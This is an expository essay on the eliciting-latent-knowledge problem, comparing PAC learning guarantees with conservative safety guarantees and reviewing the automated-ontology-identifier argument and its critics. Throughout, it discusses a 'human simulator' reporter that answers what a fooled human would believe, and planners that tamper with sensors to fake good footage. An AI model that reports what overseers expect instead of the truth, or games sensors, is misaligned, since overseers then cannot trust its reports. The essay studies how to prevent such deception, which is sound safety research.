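# Learning guarantees and safety guarantees: why a learner can fit its data and still extrapolate unsafely

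## What statistical learning promises and what a safe reporter must do

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts its trainers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the problem and used a guarded diamond as its central example.

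Statistical learning theory, a much older subject, describes when a rule that fits a sample of labelled examples will also do well on examples outside the sample. Although the two subjects seem to fit together, the theorems guarantee less than we would need in order to train the system on questions that humans can answer and then trust its answers to the rest. The diamond example makes it easy to see where the theorems stop applying.

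### The guarded diamond

ARC's imaginary security system, the SmartVault, is a building full of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them. The core of that system is a predictor, a trained model that uses the camera frames so far to forecast what the camera would show if the system carried out a candidate plan (a sequence of actions). Humans judge samples of predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure looks for plans whose predicted footage scores well.

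The predicted footage can look perfect even when the diamond is not safe, because a plan might swap the stone for a fake or tamper with the camera. Yet a predictor that forecasts this footage accurately must somehow have taken the tampering into account, because the tampering produces the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose extracting that information from the predictor. They considered adding more cameras, but sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat those too, and the owner would be installing sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

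The reporter is a function that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers a question about the world with YES or NO. Here the question is whether the diamond is still in the vault after the plan is carried out. ARC's version is a second output "head" attached to the predictor, so the reporter and predictor share the computation used to work out what is happening. A case is one situation the question can be asked about, including the plan carried out in it.

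Training the reporter requires labelled cases, and humans can label only the cases they understand. ARC suggests letting a weak AI run the vault for a while, so that any attempt at tampering is obvious to the people watching. All the training labels come from a set of cases called the easy set. Humans must label every case in this set correctly and be able to tell whether a given case belongs to it. For example, the easy set might be all cases in which the plan operates a single actuator. It need not include every case humans could label correctly.

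At least two very different reporters can fit those labels. ARC describes them in a simplified setting where the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables joined by probabilistic dependencies. The predictor's net might have a variable for each point in space, recording what occupies that point. The human net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". One reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond in the predictor's net, translates its position into the human net's terms, and so answers with what the predictor's computation implies about the world. The other, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the plan and answers with what a human evaluator would conclude from them.

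The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the easy set, because the human evaluator is always right on that set. On a plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers NO and the human simulator answers YES. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that any training method that does not favour one equally capable system over another can produce the human simulator, even when the training feedback is perfect.

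### The learning guarantee

The standard mathematical account of learning from examples is the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which grew out of a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys it. For the vault, the model's parts are as follows.

A learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate rules, each of which assigns YES or NO to every case. It receives m cases drawn independently from a probability distribution D that it does not know, each with its true label, and picks a rule from H that agrees with all of them. The error of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a new case drawn from D. We assume that some rule in H has zero error.

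Fix a tolerated error ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ. Kanade (2017), in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, a set of lecture notes, gives the number of examples that suffices:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The learning guarantee is that, with at least that many examples, the probability is at least 1−δ that every rule in H that fits them all has error at most ε.

To prove the formula, we call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule is correct on one random example with probability below 1−ε, and on all m independent examples with probability below (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

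Suppose H contains 2^20 rules, a little over a million, and set ε and δ both to 0.01. Then ln|H| is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.61. Their sum divided by 0.01 is about 1,846.8, so 1,847 examples are enough. As a check, a rule with 1% error has about a nine in a billion chance of fitting all 1,847 examples, so the chance that at least one of a million such rules fits them all is less than 1%.

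The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling H adds about 69 examples. The theorem is therefore usable even for large sets of rules. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) points out that the predictors that can be written as a C++ program of at most 10^9 bits form a finite class. At the same ε and δ, the formula gives roughly 69 billion examples for that class. Greater accuracy raises the number faster, since a tenfold cut in ε multiplies it by ten.

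But H must be limited in some way. Kanade describes a program that stores every training example with its label and outputs 0 for everything else. It fits any data, but nobody would say it had learned anything, because its "explanation" of the data is as long as the data itself.

The guarantee holds for every distribution D, and the learner doesn't need to know anything about D. However, D must be the same in training and testing.

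### Where the guarantee stops

In the theorem, the training examples and the fresh cases used to measure error are both drawn from D. When Kanade writes that a hypothesis performs well on unseen data, he means data drawn from D. Servedio defends this choice as the natural one because experience may be useful only in surroundings like those where it was gained: an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah may find that knowledge worthless in a rain forest.

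In the vault, every training label comes from the easy set, so D assigns zero probability to any case outside it. If H contains both the true rule and a rule that matches it on the easy set but gives the opposite answer everywhere else, no number of easy examples can distinguish the two. The second rule has zero error under D, which is better than the guarantee requires. If every later case lies outside the easy set, that rule will be wrong every time, and this does not contradict the theorem.

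The same reasoning applies to mixtures. If a fraction q of later cases falls outside the easy set and the rest still follow D, the worst error compatible with the guarantee is (1−q)ε + q. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.1, that is 10.9%. More easy examples shrink only the first term.

The human simulator is a more natural example than the previous rule, which perhaps nobody would train, and it also matches the truth on all the easy cases. It is wrong only where a human would be fooled, and those are the cases the owner wanted a reporter for.

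A fixed distribution would not remove the whole difficulty. Suppose later cases do follow D, and the diamond goes missing in one case out of every 2,000. A sample of 1,847 examples will contain no missing diamond about 40% of the time, and the rule that always answers YES will then fit every example. Its error is 0.05%, well under the 1% limit, yet it is wrong every time the diamond is missing. Servedio gives very rare "corner cases" like this as a reason to tolerate some error, since ruling them out might require seeing every possible instance. That is sensible for most purposes, but a system that searches for plans with attractive footage may find the rare error far more often than chance would.

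### The safety guarantee

The vault's owner must decide whether to run each plan. A wrong YES may lead to losing the diamond, while a wrong NO means discarding a plan that would have worked, so it makes sense to hold the two mistakes to different standards. A reporter is conservative if it never answers YES when the true answer is NO; wrong NO answers are allowed. The safety guarantee requires the reporter to be conservative on every case, including unfamiliar ones.

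| | Learning guarantee | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| How errors count | On average, up to ε | Case by case, with no exceptions |
| Which cases | New cases from the training distribution | All cases, including ones unlike any in training |
| Which errors | All errors, in either direction | False YES answers only |

The safety guarantee is stricter than the learning guarantee in the first two rows and more lenient in the third, so neither implies the other. For example, if 0 stands for NO and the stored labels are correct, Kanade's memorising program is conservative on every case but may still be wrong about nearly every safe plan it has not stored.

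ARC deliberately chose the demanding standard of "every case". Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, because they fear that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. They count only clear failures, in which the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model "knows" that it is wrong. For instance, the model might predict the footage correctly while the reporter answers that the event behind the footage did not happen.

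*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) changes one row of the table and leaves the others alone. It guarantees that warning systems in cars and robots fail to give an alert in at most a fraction ε of truly dangerous situations. A missed alarm corresponds to a false YES in the vault, so the guarantee limits the error that matters, and it needs only about 1/ε examples of danger. It still allows a small rate of misses. It also assumes that each new case is exchangeable with the training cases, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. A plan from outside the easy set breaks that assumption.

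*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) came closer to the safety guarantee than the PAC model that descends from it. It requires the learner to find a program that "never outputs one when it should not". The program may not give a wrong positive answer on any input, however improbable, but it may miss a small share of the true positives. The learner has to find such a program only with high probability, so it can still fail. Valiant remarks that he could forbid wrong positive answers only because the classes of rules in his paper allowed it, and that other circumstances might call for tolerating both kinds of error.

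*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) shows that, because of this restriction, some sets of rules that are easy to learn in the PAC sense are impossible to learn in Valiant's. One of its examples applies readily to the vault. Suppose there are infinitely many plans, and either all of them are safe or exactly one is not. A PAC learner can answer YES to everything until an unsafe plan turns up in the sample, and its average error will be small. A learner that must never give a false YES can ask about any plan it likes, but after finitely many questions there will be plans it has not checked, and any one of them could be the exception. It can therefore safely say YES only to plans it has already seen or asked about, which may be a negligible share of the total.

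Valiant's learner can ask an oracle, a source of correct answers, about any input. He imagines this could be a human expert or a database. The vault has no such oracle, because its human experts answer reliably only inside the easy set.

Being conservative also differs from being honest. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest when it gives the value the system considers most probable, and truthful when it matches the world. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, but otherwise they can differ. A direct translator attached to a mistaken predictor will reproduce the mistake, and a mistaken YES violates the safety guarantee. Since a mistaken NO does not, a designer could have the reporter answer NO whenever the predictor's computation leaves room for doubt. That would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because a predictor can be confidently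 wrong.

### Why one requirement is not enough

The safety guarantee alone is trivial to meet, because a reporter that answers NO to every question never gives a false YES. Luo and colleagues similarly note that an alarm system that always issues a warning satisfies their definition of safety for any ε but is useless. A slightly better reporter asks a human about each case in the easy set and answers NO to all the others. It is also conservative, but it tells the owner nothing that the human could not have told him directly.

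So we also need a generalisation guarantee, which requires the reporter to be helpful. A reporter is helpful if it answers YES to at least one case outside the easy set. The name can be confusing, because "generalisation" in statistics usually means performance on new cases from the training distribution, which the learning guarantee covers here. A reporter could have excellent generalisation in the statistical sense and never answer YES to anything outside the easy set.

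The definition of helpfulness is about as weak as it could be. A reporter is helpful if it answers YES in at least one case outside the easy set, even if that answer is wrong. A reporter that always answers YES is therefore helpful, as long as any case exists outside the easy set, but it also approves every theft.

The two trivial reporters fail in opposite ways, and requiring a reporter to be both helpful and conservative rules out both. A helpful reporter says YES to some case outside the easy set, and if it is also conservative, that YES must be right. Its builder therefore needs grounds for trusting an answer that no human label has tested, and the only labels available come from simpler cases.

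## The view that easy cases alone cannot give both guarantees

According to one view, labels from the easy set can never supply those grounds. The main argument for this view dates from February 2022, two months after ARC described the SmartVault. According to the argument, if some method reliably produced reporters that were both conservative and helpful, we could apply it repeatedly until we had answered almost every question using only a few labels on simple cases. Its proponents find this incredible and conclude that such a method probably does not exist. They hoped to turn the argument into a proof but did not succeed.

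### The automated ontology identifier

In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts that a person or model uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of enriching the training data. Their counterexample to all of these approaches is ontology identification, the problem of finding a human concept such as "diamond" inside a model that may represent the world in quite different terms.

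An automated ontology identifier is a procedure that solves this problem mechanically, without anyone having to study the predictor and work out how it functions. It receives:

- an objective question, meaning one that has a YES or NO answer in every case in some set C;
- an easy set E within C;
- a finite number of cases from E, all correctly labelled;
- a predictor that does "useful computation", a condition explained below.

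It must return a reporter that is conservative on every case in C and helpful relative to E.

The designer chooses C and can leave out ambiguous cases. For example, it is unclear whether the diamond is still in the vault if a plan grinds it to dust and leaves the dust there, or splits it and keeps both halves. The designer can also require careful wording, such as "If the predictor is perfectly accurate in this case, is the diamond in the vault?", which stops the predictor's mistakes from counting against the reporter.

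The definition requires the identifier to work for at least one easy set that real people could label perfectly. It doesn't have to work for every easy set, because some are so trivial that nobody could expect to generalise from them.

### Useful computation

The predictor is deterministic. While it runs, we record a program trace, a list of the intermediate values it computes. These could be the activations of all the neurons in a neural network, or the values of an ordinary program's variables after each statement. The trace also includes the observations, the plan and the predicted footage. The reporter takes the trace as input.

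A predictor does useful computation, relative to a question and an easy set, if some simple function of its trace is both conservative and helpful. In the vault example, the function might answer YES if two particular neurons are both active when the network produces its final output. This function qualifies if its answers have both properties when it is run on the traces of all possible cases.

The proponents' other example asks whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology. The predictor translates Hungarian into English, and may have to track the essay's topic to translate well. The easy set contains the essays that use only a child's vocabulary. An essay can be about astrology without using the word "astrology", so even a good translation may not settle the question for a human reader. But perhaps some neuron becomes active during translation only when the topic is astrology, and does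 so for at least one essay with harder vocabulary. A function that checks this neuron would then be conservative and helpful.

Without the condition, the identifier's task could be impossible. A lookup table that stored a forecast for every possible input could predict perfectly, yet it would contain no intermediate results for a reporter to use. Such a table would not fit inside the universe, but it shows that accurate prediction alone does not ensure that there is anything to find. The condition also strengthens any impossibility proof. A procedure that works with all predictors also works with the useful ones, so a proof that no procedure works with the useful ones would also rule out a procedure that works with all predictors.

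The proponents leave the meaning of "simple" open because their argument does not depend on it. If any computable function counts as simple, useful predictors should be easy to find, since the trace includes the predictor's inputs and a complicated enough function could do the whole computation from them. But the identifier would have to find the right function among a vast number of candidates. If "simple" instead means a small circuit of fixed size, the identifier's search is easier, but few predictors may happen to compute values that such a small circuit can use.

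One critic objected that a strict standard might exclude the direct translator, because translating from a very sophisticated predictor into human terms could take a large function. The proponents answer that such a predictor does not do useful computation, so the identifier need not work on it. Whoever trains the predictor must instead find one that both forecasts well and computes the right kind of intermediate results. The proponents acknowledge that this is a strange demand to make of a learning process, but they see no way to avoid some such demand.

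### The iteration

We already have a conservative reporter for the original easy set, E₀. It asks a human about every case in E₀ and answers NO to everything else. We can improve on it as follows.

1. Train a predictor that does useful computation relative to E₀, and run the identifier on labelled cases from E₀. It returns a reporter, R₁.
2. Because R₁ is both helpful and conservative, it gives at least one correct YES outside E₀.
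3. Add the new YES cases to E₀ to form a larger easy set, E₁. We can recognise its members by running R₁, and we know their correct labels.
4. Combine the two reporters into one that answers YES whenever either of them does.
5. Return to the first step with E₁ in place of E₀.

The combined reporter is conservative because it can give a false YES only if one of its members does. Let T be the set of cases whose true answer is YES, and let B₀ and B₁ be the sets of cases where the two reporters answer YES. Conservativeness means that B₀ and B₁ lie inside T, so their union does too. The same holds for any number of reporters.

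Only YES answers go into the training data. R₁ may wrongly answer NO to an unfamiliar plan, so we can't learn anything from its NO answers. Its YES answers must be perfectly reliable, because a single false one would enter the next round's training data as a fact. A weaker guarantee, such as 99% certainty, would need separate treatment.

Later rounds may need different kinds of predictors from the first. The proponents suggest recording other kinds of sensor data and changing which data the predictor sees and which it has to predict. One predictor could forecast later footage from earlier footage, another could fill in the bottom half of each frame from the top half, and a third could infer the plan from the complete video. The last two would not help in choosing plans, but training them might produce information about the vault that ordinary forecasting does not require.

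### The fixed point and the dilemma

A fixed point of this process is a combined reporter that another round would not change. The proponents claim that any fixed point answers every case in C correctly if, for every easy set containing E₀ except C itself, we can find a predictor that does useful computation.

In their proof, as long as we can find a useful predictor, the identifier returns a helpful reporter, which adds at least one case to the easy set. The process can therefore stop only when no useful predictor exists, and by assumption this happens only when the easy set contains all of C. At that point every case has a correct label.

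The claim needs a small correction because the process only adds cases whose true answer is YES. If any unsafe plan lies outside E₀, the easy set never grows to the whole of C. Once the easy set contains every case whose true answer is YES, no conservative reporter can be helpful, because there are no further cases where YES is correct. We should therefore assume only that a useful predictor exists until the easy set reaches that point. The conclusion still follows, since the combined reporter then answers YES wherever that is right and NO everywhere else.

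If C is finite, the process must reach a fixed point, because every round adds at least one case. If C is infinite, the process might go on forever. The proponents say they have not proved convergence, and that a proof would need further assumptions about the reporters.

They nevertheless use the claim to argue that an automated ontology identifier with a safety guarantee generalises "either not at all, or a lot", since a method that can go a little way beyond its easy set can go a very long way. An identifier that doesn't generalise is no use to the vault's owner, while one that generalises a lot would need labels for only a few simple plans to settle the question for any plan, however strange. The proponents doubt that those labels are enough, mainly because they think that extending a concept to deeply unfamiliar situations, or knowing when to stop, requires knowledge of human values that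 the labels don't contain.

They want an account of how the identifier would determine that it should stop using a candidate for the concept of a diamond. Simply forbidding the identifier to go past a certain point would not satisfy them, since the trace might contain an excellent candidate that gives clear answers well past that point.

The proponents looked for an outright contradiction and did not find one. They considered using David Wolpert's theory of inference devices, which treats an observer as part of the deterministic universe it observes. Wolpert proved that such a device cannot infer the opposite of its own output, and that two devices cannot infer each other. The proponents think they could use the all-knowing reporter at the fixed point to build a device that violates these results. But that would only show that identification fails for the self-referential questions Wolpert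 uses, and whether a diamond is in a vault is not one of them. They call their case for the dilemma semi-formal and their case that it has no acceptable way out informal, and they say either could be wrong.

### What an impossibility proof would leave possible

The proponents see no reason to doubt that a predictor can contain computations corresponding to human concepts, or that an automatic method could find them, perhaps even with a safety guarantee. They think it is impossible to do all this from a finite set of labels from a restricted range of cases. A proof of that impossibility would not rule out statistical learning, which offers no safety guarantee of this sort, or a reporter that is used only within the easy set.

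Interpretability research, which tries to explain what goes on inside trained models, would also remain possible. If the predictor used an unfamiliar theory of physics, researchers could examine its parts, learn the theory themselves, and then decide what "diamond" should mean in that theory. A simulated human brain could do the same work and report back, so the argument does not depend on anything special about biology. The proponents also accept that people often grasp each other's concepts from very few examples and can tell when someone else has understood, but they doubt that this resembles training a black box on labels.

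### Whether a useful predictor can always be found

The most damaging of several critics' replies to the argument concerns the assumption that a useful predictor is always available. One critic thought this assumption was unrealistic and called it the main source of the surprising result. The assumption requires the easy set, perhaps together with the training setup, to contain all the information needed for every case in C.

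For example, let C contain ten plans, all safe except the third and the seventh, and let E₀ be the first three. Suppose some predictors compute values that reveal in a simple way that plans 4, 5 and 6 are safe, but no predictor does this for plans 8, 9 and 10. The iteration adds plans 4, 5 and 6 and stops. The combined reporter then answers YES to plans 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 and NO to the rest. It is wrong about plans 8, 9 and 10, but the safety guarantee permits it to answer NO to safe plans. The identifier fully meets its definition even though it has generalised only somewhat more than "not at all" and much less than "a lot".

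The proponents say it would be rather surprising to reach "knowledge closure", a point where unanswered cases remain but no prediction problem requires a predictor to learn what is needed to answer any of them. They allow that a given model size or computing budget may have its own limit. Another critic expects such a stopping point. For instance, the logical consequences of the training examples can form a set larger than the examples but still much smaller than C. An ELK solution might cover a set like that, plus whatever follows from some fairly weak assumptions, and go no further.

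A critic asked why a reporter could not answer the easy questions and a few of the hard ones without this repetition. The proponents replied that the critic must deny either that the question has true answers, that the reporter generalises, or that it stays conservative. They said that denying any of these would mean that automated ontology identification, as they define it, is impossible.

But the critic can accept that the reporter generalises from E₀ and deny only that generalisation remains possible from every larger easy set. The definition requires the identifier to work only for some easy set, and only with a predictor that does useful computation. If no such predictor exists once the iteration has reached plan 6, the identifier has not violated the definition. The dilemma therefore doesn't follow from the definition alone.

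The assumption also becomes stronger as C grows, because it covers every easy set between E₀ and C. A critic who noticed this argued that the proponents change what they mean by C. At first it contains only cases where the question has a clear answer, but when they argue that complete success would be absurd, it seems to include cases where it is no longer clear what "the vault" means. Complete success is less absurd if C contains only the clear cases, and if it also contains the unclear ones, we had good reason to doubt the assumption from the start. Christiano and colleagues count only clear failures, so their problem involves the smaller C.

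Still, the proponents' worry about knowing when to stop applies whether or not the iteration reaches every case. In the ten-plan example, the owner of the vault doesn't know that useful predictors run out after plan 6. She trains another predictor, runs the identifier again and gets a reporter that answers YES to plan 7, which is unsafe. The identifier's guarantee holds only if its predictor does useful computation, so it doesn't cover this reporter. The proponents leave open whether anyone could recognise a useful predictor. If nobody can, the owner has no way to tell this YES from the three correct ones before it. She needs either a test for useful computation or an identifier that stays conservative even when its predictor is useless.

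### Improvement that never reaches every case

Even if useful predictors never ran out, the iteration might not get very far. One critic showed this with the Hungarian essays, using an easy set of essays with simple vocabulary and fewer than 100,000 characters. The critic considered a very modest method of improvement, which deletes the last character of an essay if it is whitespace and then classifies what is left.

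The first round adds some essays that were one character too long. The next adds essays that were two characters too long and end in at least two spaces, and so on. Every round adds new cases and every answer is correct, so each reporter is conservative and helpful. The process never ends, and in the limit it yields a classifier that strips all the spaces from the end of an essay and then applies the original classifier. It never answers for a 200,000-character essay that ends in a full stop, or for any essay with difficult vocabulary.

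The example relies on the weak definition of helpfulness, since an infinite set can supply a new trivial case every round without running out. It also shows that the limit of an endless series of improvements need not be a fixed point, because a better method could start from the whitespace-stripping classifier and improve it.

The proponents accepted the point and suggested a stronger requirement. We would assign a size to sets of cases and require each reporter to solve some percentage of those that remain. Since a conservative reporter can only add true YES cases, it makes sense to apply the percentage to these. If each round solves at least 10% of the remaining true YES cases, at most 0.9ⁿ of them are left after n rounds, which is less than 1% after 44 rounds.

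This repairs the iteration but weakens the argument. An identifier that solves a tenth of the remaining cases every time is much more powerful than one that solves a single case, so a proof that the stronger identifier cannot exist would rule out less. Someone could accept the proof and still hope for a reporter that handles a small but useful number of unfamiliar plans.

### The number of rounds

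With a finite set of cases, improvement must eventually stop, but the iteration could still take far too long. Suppose the vault has 500 actuators, each on or off, and so 2^500 possible settings. If half of them are safe and each round adds only one, the process needs about 2^499 rounds. The critic who made this calculation estimated that the universe could have performed about 10^120 operations, or roughly 2^399, since the big bang. He added that storing an arbitrary set of settings would take 2^500 bits, while the universe can hold perhaps 10^90, or about 2^299.

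The proponents answered that the scheme would still show such extrapolation to be possible in principle, and that this is already hard to believe. The reply seems right as a point of logic, since an impossibility proof need not describe a procedure that anyone could carry out. The figures are also worst cases. If each round solved a tenth of the remaining safe settings, fewer than one would be left after about 3,300 rounds, and a rule for recognising safe settings may need far less storage than a list of them. However, the proponents defined the one-case-per-round identifier, and for that identifier the calculation makes the conclusion less startling, because an owner who could never complete the process would never have a reporter that answers everything.

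### Whether repetition can add information

Other critics thought the iteration could not work because it adds no information. R₁ computes its new labels from the old labels and the predictor's trace, so the new labels could not teach us anything if we had already drawn every conclusion that this evidence supports. On this view, any justified YES in a later round was already justified before the first round.

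The proponents agree that no scheme can do better than an optimal Bayesian update, which revises every probability by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. But a real learner may fall well short of that, and the rounds could be steps in a long calculation that gradually approaches it. Similarly, the last line of a mathematical proof adds no information to the axioms, but we may need all the lines in between to reach it. Later predictors may also train on new sensor recordings, which provide new evidence about the world, though not about what people mean by "diamond".

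So the objection does not show that the iteration must fail. It leaves open how much the original labels determine, which the proponents also consider the central question. One critic suggested dropping the iteration and addressing that question directly, by describing two possible worlds where each easy case has the same label in both but some harder case has a different answer in each.

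## The view that both guarantees hold when the possible concepts are limited in advance

Suppose a harder case x is safe in one of the critic's two worlds and unsafe in the other, and the learner receives the same information in both. It will then produce the same reporter in both. If that reporter answers YES to x, the answer is false in the world where x is unsafe, so a learner that must be conservative whichever world is real has to answer NO. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the reporter would then have some chance of answering YES in the world where x is unsafe.

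The argument no longer applies if the learner can rule out one of the worlds. On this view, a learner that starts from a limited list of possible concepts can sometimes do this, and its reporter can then be both conservative and helpful. The labels still come only from easy cases, but the labels and the list together can justify a new YES.

### Answering YES only where every consistent concept does

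A concept is the set of cases to which a candidate rule gives the answer YES. Let H be the designer's list of possible concepts, and assume the true concept is on it. A concept is consistent if it agrees with every training label. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) use the standard name "version space" for the set of consistent concepts and the name "closure" for the set of cases that all of them contain. Their learner receives only YES labels. The vault's owner also has NO labels, which can remove concepts from the version space and so can enlarge the closure but never shrink it.

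The largest conservative reporter answers YES exactly on the closure. If a case is in the closure, every consistent concept contains it, and the true concept is one of them, so YES is correct. If a case is not in the closure, at least one consistent concept does not contain it. That concept might be the true one, so by the two-worlds argument the reporter must answer NO. The reporter is helpful only if the closure contains a case outside the easy set.

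One critic of the iteration gave an informal example of this behaviour, using pilots at a paragliding event. Suppose every pilot in the easy set has either both a licence and experience or neither. The concepts "licensed" and "experienced" then both fit the labels. A conservative reporter approves a newcomer with both, but not an experienced foreigner without a licence. The critic added that the system must somehow discount odd concepts. If the unqualified pilots happened to be named John, Sarah and Kelly, "not named John, Sarah or Kelly" would fit the labels too. With that concept on the list, the reporter would turn away a qualified newcomer named Sarah.

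### A grid of 100 plans

Suppose each plan sets two dials from 0 to 9, which makes 100 plans in a 10 by 10 grid. The easy plans are the ten on the diagonal, where both dials have the same setting. Humans label the five from (2,2) to (6,6) YES and the other five NO. The designer assumes that the safe plans form a rectangle, meaning that each dial has a lowest and a highest safe setting that do not depend on the other dial. Each dial has 55 possible ranges, so there are 3,025 possible rectangles.

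Thirty-five of these fit all ten labels. A rectangle that contains (2,2) and (6,6) must contain the whole square between them, which has 25 plans. That square is one of the 35, so the closure is exactly those 25 plans. Five of them are on the diagonal. No human has labelled the other 20, but their YES answers must be right if the designer's assumption is right.

If we add a single concept to the list, "in that square and on the diagonal", the reporter can no longer answer YES to any of the 20 new plans, because this concept fits every label and leaves out all 20. If we instead add the square with only the plan (3,5) removed, the reporter can no longer answer YES to that plan but still can to the other 19.

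| Concepts on the list | Number that fit the labels | New YES answers |
|---|---|---|
| All rectangles | 35 | 20 |
| All rectangles, and the square without (3,5) | 36 | 19 |
| All rectangles, and the diagonal part of the square | 36 | 0 |
| Every possible set of plans | 2^90 | 0 |

The result also depends on the labels. If (4,4) were the only YES on the diagonal, the smallest consistent rectangle would contain only that plan, and the reporter would not be helpful. In general, k neighbouring YES labels on the diagonal produce k² − k new answers.

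Suppose we return to the rectangles, add the 20 new answers to the training data and train again. Every consistent rectangle already contained those plans, so the same 35 rectangles remain and the learner gains nothing. The true rectangle might be much larger. If the first dial is safe from 2 to 9 and the second from 0 to 6, for example, there are 56 safe plans, but the reporter will approve only 25 of them, however often we repeat the process.

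Like the identifier in the ten-plan example, this learner generalises a little and stops, contrary to the dilemma. It stops even though the true rectangle is a simple rule that would take it further, because the easy labels don't distinguish that rectangle from the other 34. The proponents ask how a system would know when to stop. This one stops where the consistent concepts disagree, which it can do only because someone has already chosen which concepts to list.

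### Whether the argument proves too much

The proponents objected that the two-worlds argument would also make statistical learning impossible. Someone who trains a classifier on labelled pictures of cats and dogs might have had a different question in mind that has the same answers on those pictures. In practice, the classifier still learns to tell cats from dogs.

The argument rules out certainty about single new cases, but the learning guarantee requires only a low average error on familiar ones, so the argument does not have this consequence. Suppose humans could label any of the 100 plans and the learner saw plans picked at random from the whole grid. With 3,025 rectangles, a tolerated error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the PAC formula requires 111 random examples. On average these leave about a third of the plans unseen. Consistent rectangles may disagree about some of the unseen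 plans, and a conservative reporter must answer NO to those. Still, with probability at least 95%, every consistent rectangle is wrong about at most ten plans. A learner can pick any of them and do well on average, without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

By contrast, the 35 rectangles that fit all the diagonal labels still disagree about 62 of the other 90 plans.

The argument is also compatible with the proponents' point that people quickly grasp each other's concepts, if people consider only a few meanings and a handful of examples is enough to rule out the wrong ones.

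### Learners that never give a false YES

Valiant's 1984 paper already contains a learner that follows the rule, and this one needs no oracle. Each case is described by t statements, each true or false. A clause joins at most k of these statements or their negations with "or", as in "the door is shut or the alarm is on". Valiant assumes that the true concept is a set of such clauses, all of which must hold.

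His learner starts by requiring every possible clause. Some of these contradict each other, so at first it never answers YES. Each time it receives a safe case, it removes the clauses that the case violates. It never removes a clause that the true concept requires, because every safe case satisfies all of those. Its requirements therefore stay at least as strict as the true ones, and it cannot give a false YES, no matter how few examples it has received or where they came from.

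Having too few examples only makes the learner refuse more safe cases. With 20 facts and clauses of at most two, there are 820 possible clauses. By Valiant's bound, about 165,000 safe examples are enough to give the learner a 99% chance of refusing at most 1% of safe cases. This bound assumes that later cases follow the same distribution as the examples, but the protection against false YES answers does not depend on that assumption.

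We can run this learner on the vault's easy set, the plans that operate a single actuator. Suppose there are 20 actuators and humans find that 12 of them are safe to operate alone. If k is 1, each clause is one fact, such as "actuator 3 is off". After seeing the 12 safe plans, the learner has only the clauses that require the other eight actuators to be off. It therefore answers YES to all 4,096 combinations of the 12, and 4,084 of those plans are outside the easy set.

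If k is 2, the list of possible clauses includes "actuator 1 is off or actuator 2 is off" and the same clause for every other pair. All the single-actuator plans satisfy these clauses, so the learner never drops them and never approves a plan that operates two or more actuators. Only one of the 4,084 new YES answers remains, the one for the plan that operates nothing. Changing k from 2 to 1 amounts to assuming that actuators that are harmless alone are harmless together. Nobody could learn that by operating them one at a time, and it may well be false in a vault with an ingenious planner.

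In 1987, B. K. Natarajan began the study of which lists of concepts let a learner avoid false YES answers altogether. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) states his theorem, which gives two necessary and jointly sufficient conditions. First, the list must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its concepts can label in every possible way. Second, the list must be minimally consistent, meaning that whenever some concepts fit the labels, one of them lies inside all the others. The learner can then output that smallest concept, which is the closure.

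A list satisfies this second condition if it is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two concepts on the list is also on the list. Rectangles and Valiant's sets of clauses both have this property. A standard method for such lists, the closure algorithm, ignores the NO examples and outputs the smallest concept containing all the YES examples. In the grid, the five NO labels reduce the number of consistent rectangles from 144 to 35 but leave the 25 YES answers unchanged.

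A learner that avoids false YES answers this way needs about as many examples as one that may err in both directions, provided the list is closed under intersection. According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), the closure algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that this is the best possible up to a constant factor for every such list. The bound on the algorithm's error again covers only familiar cases, and all of that error consists of refusing safe ones.

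*PAC Learning with Improvements* also considers people who change themselves so that a classifier will accept them. It shows that the closure algorithm works in this setting whenever the list is closed under intersection and has a finite VC dimension. In the vault case, a planner similarly moves towards whatever the reporter approves, so a false YES would attract plans. The comparison is limited because the people start from a fixed distribution and a planner need not.

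Many ordinary lists of concepts are not closed under intersection, and for some of them the learner must refuse very often. Hanneke and colleagues explain that a learner without an oracle can avoid false YES answers only if the VC dimension stays small after we add all the intersections to the list. Half-planes fail this test. Suppose a straight line separates the safe plans from the unsafe ones, and all the safe plans the learner has seen lie on a circle. Any half-plane containing those plans also contains the polygon with them as corners, but the learner can't be certain that a plan outside the polygon is safe. A new plan on the circle is always outside the polygon, so even after a million examples the learner refuses it.

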